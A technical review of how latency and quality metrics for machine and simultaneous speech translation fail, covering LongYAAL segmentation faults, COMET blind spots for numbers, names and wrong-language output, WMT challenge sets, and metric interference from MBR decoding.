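The test works less well with the older metrics because they give high latency scores, which reduce the share of words expected to arrive in time. For System D, the AL of 3.3 s predicts a share of 67%, while the DAL of 6.6 s predicts 34%, much closer to the actual 20%.

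AL's cut-off can also cause errors in the other direction. Parcollet and colleagues argue that it rewards a system for stopping simultaneous translation near the end of a sentence. AL counts the full delay of every word written just before the audio ends, but if the system holds those words back until the audio has finished, AL counts only the first of them. System E, also invented, is the same as System D except that it writes its last eight words at 9.5 s instead of 10 s. None of its words appear later than System D's, and most appear earlier.

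| | A | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL and LAAL | 3.0 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s |
| DAL | 3.0 s | 6.6 s | 6.2 s |
| YAAL | 3.0 s | 1.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Share expected from YAAL | 70% | 90% | 66% |
| Share observed | 70% | 20% | 100% |

AL makes System E look slightly slower than System D. YAAL makes it look more than three times slower, so moving the cut-off by one word has increased the reward for holding words back. A developer could improve a system's YAAL score by delaying its output for half a second.

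The companion test would catch System D, but because it averages over a whole test set, it could miss a system that behaves like D only occasionally. A system that behaved like A on four sentences out of five and like D on the fifth would have a YAAL of 2.6 s instead of 3.0 s. Its expected share would be 74% and its observed share 60%, but the test has no fixed threshold, so it is unclear whether this 14-point gap should count against the system.

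### Averages and outliers

A sentence-by-sentence count is harder to evade. In *Going Beyond Your Expectations in Latency Metrics for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Iranzo-Sánchez, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) propose one called over-wait, which is the share of segments longer than five seconds in which the latency score reaches a set fraction of the segment's length. A score equal to the full length means the system wrote nothing until the speaker had finished. In the logs of one team that translated English into Chinese at IWSLT 2022, this happened in 6.2% of the longer segments at the low-latency setting, 15.7% at the medium setting and 32.6% at the high-latency setting.

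Nothing looked wrong in that team's average scores. At the high-latency setting, its mean LAAL was 4.1 s, close to the 3.6 s and 3.9 s of its two rivals, and it had the best BLEU score of the three.

The paper's wider argument is that a mean describes latency badly. For every system and latency metric that the researchers examined, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the delays followed a normal distribution. Most systems had a long tail of very slow segments. Two entries in the 2024 English–Japanese competition had the same mean, with all latencies here measured by LAAL:

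| | Mean | Median | Slowest 10% above | Slowest 1% above | Maximum | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 2 | 2.4 s | 2.0 s | 4.2 s | 7.5 s | 31.3 s | 19.3 |
| Team 3 | 2.4 s | 2.2 s | 3.5 s | 4.8 s | 10.4 s | 17.9 |

Team 2 wins on mean latency and BLEU. But in a live broadcast, a 31-second delay could put the translation out of step with the speaker for some time afterwards, so the researchers consider Team 3's system the better choice. They recommend that papers report the median, the high percentiles and over-wait along with the mean. All of these measures require only existing logs, with no new system runs or human annotation.

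### Whether the yardstick favours YAAL

YAAL and true latency both leave out tail words, so they agree partly because of this shared choice. Including tail words can reverse a ranking, as it does for Systems A and D. Suppose the source has ten words of one second each, and each output word translates the source word in the same position. Without tail words, true latency is 2.0 s for A and zero for D. If tail words were counted at the times recorded in the log, it would be 1.7 s for A and 2.8 s for D, and AL's ranking of A ahead of D would be correct.

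Polák and colleagues have good reason to leave out tail words, because a tail word's logged time reflects where someone cut the audio and how SimulEval signals the cut. It doesn't show when, or whether, the system would have written that word for a live audience. They regard latency as undefined for a system that writes nothing until the end signal, whereas DAL gives the length of the segment.

But a missing measurement isn't evidence that a system is fast. The gap between YAAL's 96% and the older metrics' 56% to 74% mainly shows that the older metrics count words the yardstick excludes. It doesn't prove that listeners' judgements of the degenerate systems would match YAAL's scores, and no listeners took part in the study.

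The comparison without those systems is more informative because the metrics then differ less in what they measure. LAAL comes within a percentage point of YAAL, so the new cut-off brings only a small improvement outside the degenerate cases. The researchers mainly recommend no longer cutting the audio into sentences, which would remove nearly all tail words.

### Continuous audio

In long-form evaluation, a system receives a whole talk, and the software never signals the end of a sentence. If the system starts quickly and then stalls, the speaker keeps talking and the delay visibly grows. However, the latency formulas compare the system with an ideal translator who writes at a steady pace, and no real talk keeps a steady pace for ten minutes. Evaluators therefore need to divide the output to match the reference sentences before calculating latency, a step called resegmentation.

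StreamLAAL (2024) applies LAAL to the pieces. It relies on mWERSegmenter, a 2005 tool that places the boundaries to minimise word errors against the reference. If the tool puts the first word of a sentence at the end of the previous one, that word's delay changes by seconds. StreamLAAL also keeps LAAL's cut-off, so it ignores most of the words a system writes after the corresponding source sentence has ended, even though in continuous audio these are ordinary words with real delays.

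Polák and colleagues replaced both parts. Their tool, SoftSegmenter, matches output words with reference words by how many characters they share, so words with different endings can still match, but it doesn't match punctuation with words. It also checks when the system wrote each word and never matches it with a sentence the speaker had not yet begun. Their metric, LongYAAL, counts every word of each sentence, including those written after the speaker finished the sentence, except for words written after the entire recording has ended.

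They tested the metrics on 594 pairs of systems from IWSLT's 2025 competition, again comparing them with true latency. The table gives the share of pairs that each metric ordered correctly, first on undivided output and then on output divided by SoftSegmenter.

| Formula | Undivided | With SoftSegmenter |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 39% | 71% |
| AL | 66% | 92% |
| ATD | 61% | 93% |
| DAL | 57% | 94% |
| LAAL | 61% | 95% |
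| YAAL | 61% | 95% |

StreamLAAL scored 82%, compared with 95% in the LAAL row. Both use the same formula, so the 13-point improvement came from the better segmentation. All the formulas except AP are within three points of one another. DAL and ATD, which did badly on pre-cut sentences, recover once tail words are rare. LongYAAL is slightly ahead on pairs whose true latencies clearly differ, with 99% compared with 97% for LAAL.

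The researchers also joined short-form outputs back together so they could compare the tools on text whose correct boundaries they knew. Latency rankings were 86.4% accurate with mWERSegmenter and 94.0% with SoftSegmenter. Rankings by COMET, the learned quality metric, were more than 99% accurate with either tool. A few misplaced words hardly alter the meaning of a passage, but each can add or remove several seconds of measured delay. mWERSegmenter had worked well for scoring quality but was a poor choice for latency, and quality scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

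These long-form results are better evidence for the new method than the short-form ones, because true latency and the metrics tested against it now both count nearly all the words. However, the two are not fully independent. The researchers had to segment each long translation before matching its words to the source, so segmentation errors can affect both.

The older measure, StreamLAAL, is still in use. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) reports it, while Tan, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) report LongYAAL in *SimPOTrans*, so readers can't compare the two papers' figures directly.

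### Faults in the repaired metric

The paper that introduced LongYAAL warned that developers might tune their systems to it and get worse results in real use. In 2026, IWSLT sorted entries by LongYAAL, with limits of two and four seconds, and teams aimed for the limits. For *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, Sharipov Ortega and Macháček (2026) searched over two settings: the amount of new audio per step and the margin the system keeps from the end of the audio. Their best Czech–English result under the two-second limit had a LongYAAL of 1,997 ms and a BLEU score of 27.8, while a setting with a LongYAAL of 1,652 ms reached only 22.7 BLEU.

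Choosing the best setting below a limit is sensible engineering, but it favours any setting whose delay the metric understates. Another team at the same competition, Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues, from the group that had argued for reporting distributions the year before, found such settings. They expected LongYAAL to rise with the amount of audio per step, but when they varied that amount in an early version of their English–Italian system, the score dropped at two settings.

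In those runs the system had stopped translating partway through a talk. The segmenter assigned single words from the system's last sentences to the remaining reference sentences. Since the system had written those words before the speaker reached the remaining sentences, their delays were large negative numbers. SoftSegmenter's rule against matching words with future sentences was meant to prevent negative delays, but evidently didn't prevent these.

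The averaging made the damage worse. LongYAAL takes the mean delay of each sentence and then the mean over sentences, so a stray word that stands alone in a sentence weighs as much as a sentence of thirty words. Suppose a talk has 100 sentences of 20 words, and a system translates the first 90 with a steady delay of 3 seconds before it stops. The segmenter moves ten of its last words to the ten missing sentences, where they have an average delay of −10 seconds. The official average is then

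(90 × 3 − 10 × 10) ÷ 100 = 1.7 s

and a system that lost a tenth of the talk qualifies for the two-second class. Its quality score would suffer, but its latency score would look excellent. Averaging over words instead of sentences gives 2.9 s. In the team's experiments, too, the word-level average rose steadily with the amount of audio per step, as it should. The team notes that people could easily overlook the fault, because the usual check looks for empty sentences and in these runs the sentences weren't empty.

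The team fixed its own system by letting it rewrite its last two words when it stalled, and published the word-level average for its final entries next to the official score. It also measured delay from the end of the spoken word, as speech recognition researchers normally do, instead of from the moment when the ideal translator would begin a word, as metrics of the AL family do. For the low-latency English–German entry, the official score was 1.89 s. With both changes to the metric it was 1.51 s, close to the 1.53 s that the team calculated as the true latency. For Czech–English, the corrected score was 1.07 s and the calculated true latency was 1.51 s, so the corrected metric can still understate the delay by nearly a third.

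LongYAAL's inventors had tested it only on systems that cannot revise what they have written. The 2026 competition allowed revision, as *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes, and the low-latency entries from Iranzo-Sánchez and colleagues depended on it. Earlier research had considered revision small if it erased fewer than 0.2 words per word of the final translation. The team's basic German and Italian entries stayed below that level, but the two Chinese entries reached 0.38 and 0.53. The study that validated LongYAAL offers no evidence on how well the metric ranks systems that revise this much.

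Spoken output is harder to segment. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Xue, Ouyang and Li, 2026) uses speech recognition to transcribe a system's spoken translation, with a time for each word. It then divides the transcript with SEGALE, which finds the sentences in the output and then matches them with the source by meaning. On English–Chinese conference talks, SEGALE divided 90.9% of the output correctly, compared with 79.1% for SoftSegmenter. SoftSegmenter often attached the beginning of a sentence to the one before it, or the end to the one after. It also made errors when the reference kept a foreign expression that the system had translated, because the two versions shared few characters.

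The comparison covers one language pair and five talks of about ten minutes each, and Xue and colleagues did not test whether the better segmentation changes any system's ranking. The earlier results suggest that it might, because the same kind of boundary error had lowered StreamLAAL's accuracy by 13 points.

Their method also revealed a delay that doesn't show up in short recordings. When a spoken translation takes longer than the original, a system that can't skip anything falls further behind with every sentence. Chinese translations were usually shorter than the English source, by roughly half a second to two and a half seconds per sentence, and the system that made the best Chinese translations kept up with the speaker. Japanese translations were up to three seconds longer per sentence. Near the end of the English–Japanese talks, translated sentences were finishing more than 200 seconds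 after the speaker had finished the originals.

The average scores barely show this. For English–Japanese, the study reports a mean latency of 9.4 s for Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a commercial system, and 2.4 s for SeamlessStreaming, an older multilingual model. One reason may be a rule the method adopts from LongYAAL, which excludes everything a system says after the talk has ended. The further a system falls behind, the more of its most delayed output the average omits.

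## Probing quality metrics for bad translations they score highly

Researchers can recompute a latency score by hand, but they can't find the faults in a learned quality metric like COMET by reading its millions of parameters. Instead, they probe the metric by giving it translations they know are bad and looking for ones that still score well. If they do this early enough, they can find a blind spot before translation systems begin to exploit it.

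### Decoding as a search for blind spots

It is hard to know which bad translations to try. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the metric being tested, COMET, to pick them. They trained ordinary translation models between English and German and drew 100 random samples for each test sentence. Random samples contain more errors than normal output does. They then applied MBR decoding, which selected the sample that COMET scored as most similar to the rest. If COMET is insensitive to a certain kind of error, that kind should turn up unusually often in the selected translations.

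The researchers read these translations next to ones selected with chrF++, a metric that counts shared characters and words. One German sentence says that Green left a band in 1970. The translation selected with chrF++ had the right year, while the one selected with COMET had 1980. In another case, the translation selected with COMET misspelled the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the correct number or name.

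They then used a program to check about 2,000 sentences. For numbers, they reviewed every apparent mismatch by hand and discarded the false alarms, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". For people's names, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of names in the output that are correct with the share of names in the reference that appear in the output.

| Metric used to select | Wrong numbers | Names, German–English (F1) | Names, English–German (F1) |
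|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

A second human translation scored 73.7 and 77.7 on names. The 2021 version of COMET did worst, with about one number in six wrong, although it was trained on ratings from MQM, the more careful protocol.

MBR decoding uses COMET to compare flawed samples with one another, which COMET is not meant to do, so the method might have caused the errors. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail at a time in a correct translation and recorded how far its score fell. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 points on average and changing a name by 0.068, while the same kinds of change to an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.232. When they compared the translations with human references instead of samples, the penalties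 grew to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, so the gap remained. BLEU penalised wrong numbers and names more than wrong nouns.

Replacing a single digit lowered the score by only 0.024 points in English output and 0.011 in German. Switching to a second, equally valid human translation changed the score by 0.111 on average, up or down. A translation with the wrong year can therefore beat a correct one if its wording scores slightly higher. An earlier test at WMT did not reveal this problem because COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. In practice, competing translations differ in many ways at once, and the penalty for a wrong number is too small to determine which one scores higher.

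### Training the weakness away

COMET might have missed these errors because its training data rarely contained them. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore took translations from that data, corrupted a number or name in each, and lowered the human score by a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 such examples to the original 640,000 and retrained the metric. The table shows how many points each kind of error took off COMET's score before retraining and after retraining with the largest penalty.

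| Changed detail | Original COMET | Retrained COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.037 | 0.393 |
| Name | 0.068 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary noun | 0.232 | 0.337 |

The repair looks complete by this measure, except that replacing a single digit still lowers the score less than the same change to a noun. But when the researchers used the retrained metric for MBR decoding again, the selected translations improved only modestly. For English–German, the F1 score for numbers rose from 89.1 to 90.2, compared with 91.4 for BLEU and 93.4 for chrF++. For names it rose from 54.2 to 60.5, still below the scores for both older metrics. Larger amounts of synthetic data didn't help. The researchers suspect that XLM-R, the pre-trained language model inside COMET, represents different numbers so similarly that later training can hardly separate them.

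Retraining increased COMET's penalty for a wrong number tenfold but changed its average correlation with human rankings of systems, the standard meta-evaluation measure, by no more than 0.006. A metric's developers could therefore introduce or remove a blind spot of this size without noticing any change in the correlation they normally report.

Metrics have since changed considerably. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes entries built on large language models instead of XLM-R, including MetricX-25, which Google trained from its 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Another entry, SEGALE-QE, first matches the translation's sentences with those of the source, then gives the worst possible score to any that are missing or extra. This penalty is a fixed rule, so it doesn't depend on the metric having learned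 to penalize omissions.

It's unclear whether any of this fixed the weakness with numbers and names, because none of the challenge sets in WMT's 2025 competition tested it. The same competition also tested how well metrics could mark the exact location of errors. The best ones rarely exceeded an F1 score of 35%, far below the score of a second human annotator in most languages. COMET-22, a later version that still contains XLM-R, remained one of the competition's standard baselines.

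### Empty, random and wrong-language output

Some probes use output that no competent translator would deliver. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested COMET-22, whose scores run from 0 to 1, on empty lines, fluent sentences from unrelated texts, and the same sentences with their words shuffled.

| Output | English–German | German–English | English–Chinese |
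|---|---|---|---|
| Real online system | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.434 |
| Unrelated, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.419 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.392 |

COMET-22 does not give an empty line the 0 that human raters would, probably because its training data contained no empty translations. Real output still scores much higher on average than worthless output, so a system could not win a competition by submitting empty translations. Scores for individual sentences are less reliable. COMETKiwi, the QE version, scored an empty line higher than the real translation for 8 of 550 German–English segments. In the other seven language directions, this happened in fewer than 0.4% of segments.

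Output in the wrong language was a more serious problem. The researchers swapped a system's Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese translations of the same English texts. When the target language was Ukrainian, correct Ukrainian output scored 0.832 and Russian output scored 0.807. Chinese output scored 0.540, still higher than the 0.472 for unrelated Ukrainian sentences. Lavie and colleagues calculate that if two systems differ by 0.017 on COMET-22, there is an 80% chance that human ratings will not significantly favor the lower-scoring system. A system that always answered in Russian would lose only 0.025, about one and a half times that difference.

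The researchers also showed that a metric can learn to reward something unrelated to quality. Systems at WMT had received higher human scores in 2021 than in 2019, so the researchers trained a version of COMET on translations labelled with their year. They then scored the same test set repeatedly, changing only the label. The average score was 0.737 with "2019" in front of every sentence and 0.749 with "2021". Real translations don't carry year labels, but their subject matter and style can also be associated with higher or lower scores in the training data. The researchers suggest that someone could raise a biomedical translation's score by making it look like a news translation.

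### Faults in the software and the reporting

Zouhar and colleagues traced other misleading scores to the way people ran COMET. On computers with an old version of Python, the usual installation command installed an outdated COMET package, with no obvious warning in the results. The same model then scored the same English–Chinese translations 0.911 instead of 0.862, and the English–German ones 0.796 instead of 0.837. A team's score could therefore shift by more than the margin between competing systems because of the software on its computer.

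Compressing the COMET model to save time could do more damage. Storing its parameters as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones made no meaningful difference. With 8-bit numbers, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the scores. But the share of system pairs that COMET ordered correctly fell from 88.5% to 38.5%, worse than random guessing.

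Readers often can't check for such differences. The researchers examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 50 (12%) reported COMET scores without specifying the model. They released a small program, sacreCOMET, that prints the software version, model and numerical precision in one line for authors to copy into a paper.

These faults are straightforward to repair, unlike the ones inside the model. For bad output, the researchers recommend rules outside the metric. Evaluators should give a 0 to empty translations and to any that language identification software finds are in the wrong language, and use BLEU or chrF as a second check. These rules don't fix COMET's blind spots, but they stop certain translations from benefiting from them.

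### Breakers and Builders

A challenge set makes a probe reusable. Each example has a source text, one or more translations and usually a reference. One design pairs a good translation with a bad one, and the metric passes if it scores the good one higher.

WMT has organised this work as a contest between two groups, Breakers and Builders, following a format that other language researchers introduced in 2017. In the Breaking Round, the Breakers write examples that they expect metrics to get wrong. In the Scoring Round, the Builders, who develop the metrics, run them on these examples. In the Analysis Round, the Breakers receive all the scores and work out which metrics failed. Because the Breakers choose which weaknesses to test and write the analysis, the process doesn't rely on developers to look for faults in their own metrics.

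In the 2026 edition, Breakers had to submit their challenge sets by 16 July (WMT, 2026). Builders received the test data a week later and had until 2 August to return scores. Breakers got the results on 3 August, four days before papers were due, which left little time to investigate anything unexpected. WMT also asked for each example's identifier to include the name of its challenge set. Unless the organisers removed these names before the Scoring Round, a Builder could tell which examples came from challenge sets and treat them differently.

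That edition invited challenge sets for a new task, in which a metric must decide whether a segment is free of errors and can be published without human review. A blind spot in the metric would let a wrong number or name go straight to readers. The organisers published their findings in October. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on multilingual translation models, lists them under a title that describes compact open models as competitive evaluators.

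### Four challenge sets from 2025

Breakers submitted four sets to the 2025 competition. Lavie and colleagues summarise the results.

| Challenge set | What it tests | Language pairs | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDrift | Translations that start correctly and then drift off topic | 3 | 3,326 |
| GAMBIT+ | Gender of people in named occupations | 33 | 289,443 |
| MSLC25 | Poor translations, empty text and wrong languages | 2 | 369 |
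| SSA-MTE | Real translations involving African languages | 11 | 12,769 |

CoDrift used language models to write fluent but irrelevant continuations, with controlled variation in length and closeness to the topic. QE models such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores. MSLC25 found that some metrics still gave unexpected scores to empty text a year after the COMET study recommended a simple rule for handling it.

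GAMBIT+ uses source sentences in English, Turkish and Finnish that mention an occupation but not the person's gender. Each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical, so a fair metric should give them nearly equal scores. All ten metrics in the analysis showed statistically significant differences between the two versions' scores. Most scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning.

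With thousands of sentences per language pair, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. The gap was below 4% for one family of metrics, above 70% for rankedCOMET and above 100% for UvA-MT. These percentages also call for some caution, because rankedCOMET converts COMET-22's scores into ranks, which can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in rank.

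Unlike the other sets, SSA-MTE uses human ratings of output from six real translation systems, so its results reflect errors that users encounter. Most metrics correlated with the human ratings at below 0.4, and at around 0.1 for Portuguese–Emakhuwa. chrF, which only counts shared characters, did about as well as MetricX-25, the strongest trained neural metric tested.

### How often real systems make the tested errors

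A probe can prove that a metric has a blind spot, but it gives little evidence of how often real systems benefit from it. Amrhein and Sennrich used random samples because such samples contain many errors. When the same translation models used beam search, their output matched the numbers in the source better than any MBR output did. COMET's weakness with numbers therefore did less harm when researchers scored ordinary systems, and mattered more once developers began using COMET to select translations.

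Wrong-language output went from an artificial test to a real problem within about a year. In the 2025 competition, some systems wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, mixed other languages into Bhojpuri, or wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of the requested Cyrillic. The organisers' automatic filter found no major problem with these systems and passed them to human annotators.

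Lavie and colleagues then tested which metrics could have caught the failures. They counted a translation as catastrophic if the first annotator had given it fewer than 10 points out of 100, and for each metric they chose the cut-off that best separated these translations from the rest. The table gives the resulting F1 scores. The metric in the last row, sentinel-src, is deliberately given only the source text, not the translation.

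| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
| COMETKiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The Arabic figures are less impressive when compared with the last row, because so many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that a metric could reach 76% without evaluating any of them. For Serbian, chrF was among the weakest metrics, although the COMET study had recommended it as a safeguard against wrong-language output. The other safeguard, language identification, might also have failed here, since Serbian in the Latin alphabet is still Serbian. These real failures were subtler than those in the 2024 probe, which used whole texts in clearly different languages.

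The 2025 results also suggest that systems were benefiting from metrics' blind spots, though they do not show which ones. The organisers removed the systems that might have been tuned to a metric and recalculated how well each metric ranked the rest. On soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain each ranking is, COMET-22 improved from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF hardly changed.

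The metric that improved most, from 0.572 to 0.684, was sentinel-cand, another handicapped metric, which sees only the translation. Developers had little reason to tune a system to it, so tuned systems may have picked up a style that learned metrics in general overrate. However, the remaining systems were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services, so the different mix of systems could account for part of the change.

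### What happens to a probe after publication

Challenge sets depend on someone guessing the right weakness. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) criticizes challenge sets for translation systems for relying on prior assumptions about what is hard to translate, and the same criticism applies to challenge sets for metrics. MBR decoding needs fewer assumptions because it searches through whatever errors the samples contain, but someone still has to notice the pattern in the translations the metric chooses. Amrhein and Sennrich also saw reversed meanings and nonsensical German compound words among COMET's choices, but measured only the errors with numbers and names.

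A published challenge set can also become training data. Developers already train metrics on old competition results. MetricX-25, for example, was trained on human ratings collected at WMT between 2015 and 2023. If a developer adds a challenge set to the training data, a better score on that set no longer shows that the weakness is gone. In a small example of this, the retrained COMET passed most of the tests that resembled its new training examples but still selected too many wrong numbers when choosing from 100 fresh samples. Publishing a probe's method is less risky than publishing its examples, because anyone can draw new samples from a new translation model.

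WMT reduces the risk by collecting new sets each year and keeping them from Builders until the Scoring Round. But because the examples and topics change, it's hard to tell whether metrics have improved on an old weakness. Reusing a private set every year would measure progress better, but the organisers would have to either run the metrics themselves or give a copy to every Builder who scores it.

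## Experiments that select translations and score them with the same metric

Probing shows which errors a metric overlooks, but not how much a system's score rises when its developers use that metric to build it. Researchers can measure this increase with controlled experiments in which they take one translation model, vary only the metric that guides it, and score every version with several metrics. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They called the resulting distortion "metric interference", which occurs when developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to guide a system's translations and to evaluate them.

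Interference is direct when a metric selects among finished translations, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it changes the model itself, for example by selecting the training texts. The researchers expected direct interference to distort scores more. They tested one case of each on WMT's 2023 test set, translating in both directions between English and German and between English and Chinese.

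### Filtering the training data

Developers usually have far more translated text than they need, much of it poor, so they often keep only the examples a QE model scores highest. Pombal and colleagues trained four versions of Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model from Google, on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version learned from a random sample, and the other three learned from the top-scoring examples on COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. These selections had at most 3% of their examples in common.

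The table shows the results for English–Chinese. MetricX estimates errors, so a lower score is better.

| Training data chosen by | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
| COMETKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 26.1 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

Each learned metric gives its highest score to the model trained on the translations it selected. A developer who relied on any one of them would conclude that it was also the best filter. But filtering beats random sampling according to all three.

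This self-preference largely disappears in the other three directions. The model trained on COMETKiwi's selection scored best on all nine evaluation metrics for translation into English, and on eight of the nine for English–German. Even xCOMET scored it above the model trained on xCOMET's selection. Indirect interference through training data therefore seems weak enough that other differences between the models can outweigh it.

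### Choosing among finished translations

For direct interference, the researchers used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation. It produced 20 candidates for each sentence, and MBR decoding chose one of them with COMET-22, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step and uses no metric. These are some of the English–Chinese results:

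| Selected with | COMET-22 | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Selecting translations with COMET-22 raised their COMET-22 score by 1.16 points. Between ordinary systems, a lead that large would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Yet BLEURT fell slightly and chrF fell by 3.5 points. In the other three translation directions, selecting with either COMET-22 or BLEURT raised both scores, but chrF still fell. Results were similar with a larger model and a pool of 50 candidates.

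Language models that grade translations have the same problem. When Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading text, selected the Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET-22 score fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

Average scores can't show whether COMET's gain is an ordinary improvement that chrF doesn't detect, so the researchers compared two changes segment by segment. When they replaced Tower's 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter version, without using a metric to select translations, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When they kept the smaller model and selected translations with COMET, the two metrics moved together on about 63% of segments, and COMET rose while chrF fell on roughly a third. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

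Pombal and colleagues found that COMET also drifted away from human ratings, in the same way it had drifted from chrF. They used WMT's 2024 English–Chinese data, which include human scores for GPT-4 and for Tower-v2-70B with COMET-based MBR decoding, and compared each with four systems that had not used COMET. They show the shift in a plot but don't calculate how much agreement was lost. The shift also affected the competition itself, where the Tower system came first in every language pair on automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation.

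### Why a different metric may not help

Researchers who know about the problem usually select translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. This works if the two metrics have nothing in common except that both track quality. Learned metrics rarely meet that condition, because most are trained on similar collections of human ratings. COMET-22 and COMETKiwi also start from the same language model, XLM-R.

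A made-up example shows how selecting and scoring translations with the same metric affects the scores. Suppose that metric A gives a translation the score q + s + a and metric B gives it q + s + b, where q is the translation's real quality, s is an error that both metrics share, and a and b are each metric's own error.

score A = q + s + a

score B = q + s + b

Suppose also that these all vary independently and by the same amount across candidates. Choosing the candidate with the highest A then favours q, s and a equally. If selection raises A by 3 points, on average one point comes from better quality, one from shared error and one from A's own error, so B rises by 2 points. An evaluator who switches from A to B removes some of the inflation but still measures twice the real gain.

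Pombal and colleagues found this pattern when they selected translations with BLEURT and evaluated them with COMET. COMET scores shifted much as they had when the researchers selected with COMET, but by less. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They drew 256 English–German candidates per sentence from a small translation model and never used COMETKiwi for selection. COMETKiwi scores rose by 0.6 points when they selected with chrF, 1.2 with BLEURT and 4.9 with COMET. This comparison used only automatic metrics, so some of the 4.9 points may be real improvement, but COMETKiwi is plainly a poor independent check on COMET.

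It's hard to tell in advance which metrics are independent enough of the one used for selection. On ordinary translations, COMET-22's scores for individual segments correlate more closely with chrF (0.67) than with COMETKiwi (0.56). But selecting translations with COMET-22 raised COMETKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores. Two metrics can correlate on ordinary translations because both respond to quality or because both make the same mistakes, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

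### Correcting the score with MintAdjust

Since every available metric may be distorted, Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the interfering metric instead of replacing it. Their method, MintAdjust, estimates the score that COMET would have given a translation if nobody had used COMET to choose it.

First, MintAdjust needs translations from a system that did not use the metric. In the main experiment, these came from Tower-v2 with greedy decoding. The researchers score each translation with COMET and four other metrics (chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX). They then train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four. They train a separate forest for each language pair, and training requires no human ratings.

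For the ranking, the random forest predicts an adjusted COMET score for each translation from the four other scores alone. Each system's score is the average of its adjusted scores over the test set. If COMET rates a translation far higher than the other scores would normally imply, the adjusted score excludes the excess. The four other scores may be inflated too, but the researchers expected them to be less inflated than COMET and hoped their biases would partly cancel out.

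They tested the method on the 11 language pairs of WMT's 2024 competition. They measured soft pairwise accuracy on every pair of systems that included the Tower system with MBR decoding. The last column covers only that system's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three strong general-purpose models.

| Method | All pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
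| COMETKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, the interfering metric | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.8080 | 0.6506 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

AutoRank, which the organisers used for that year's preliminary ranking, averages rescaled scores from several metrics. MetaMetrics-MT learns to predict human ratings from other metrics' scores, so, unlike MintAdjust, it needs human ratings for training.

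MintAdjust scores highest in both columns, but over all pairs it improves on uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001. Among strong systems the improvement is 0.007, based on just 32 comparisons. The correction failed badly for English–Ukrainian, where MintAdjust scored 0.715, compared with 0.814 for COMET, and only chrF did worse.

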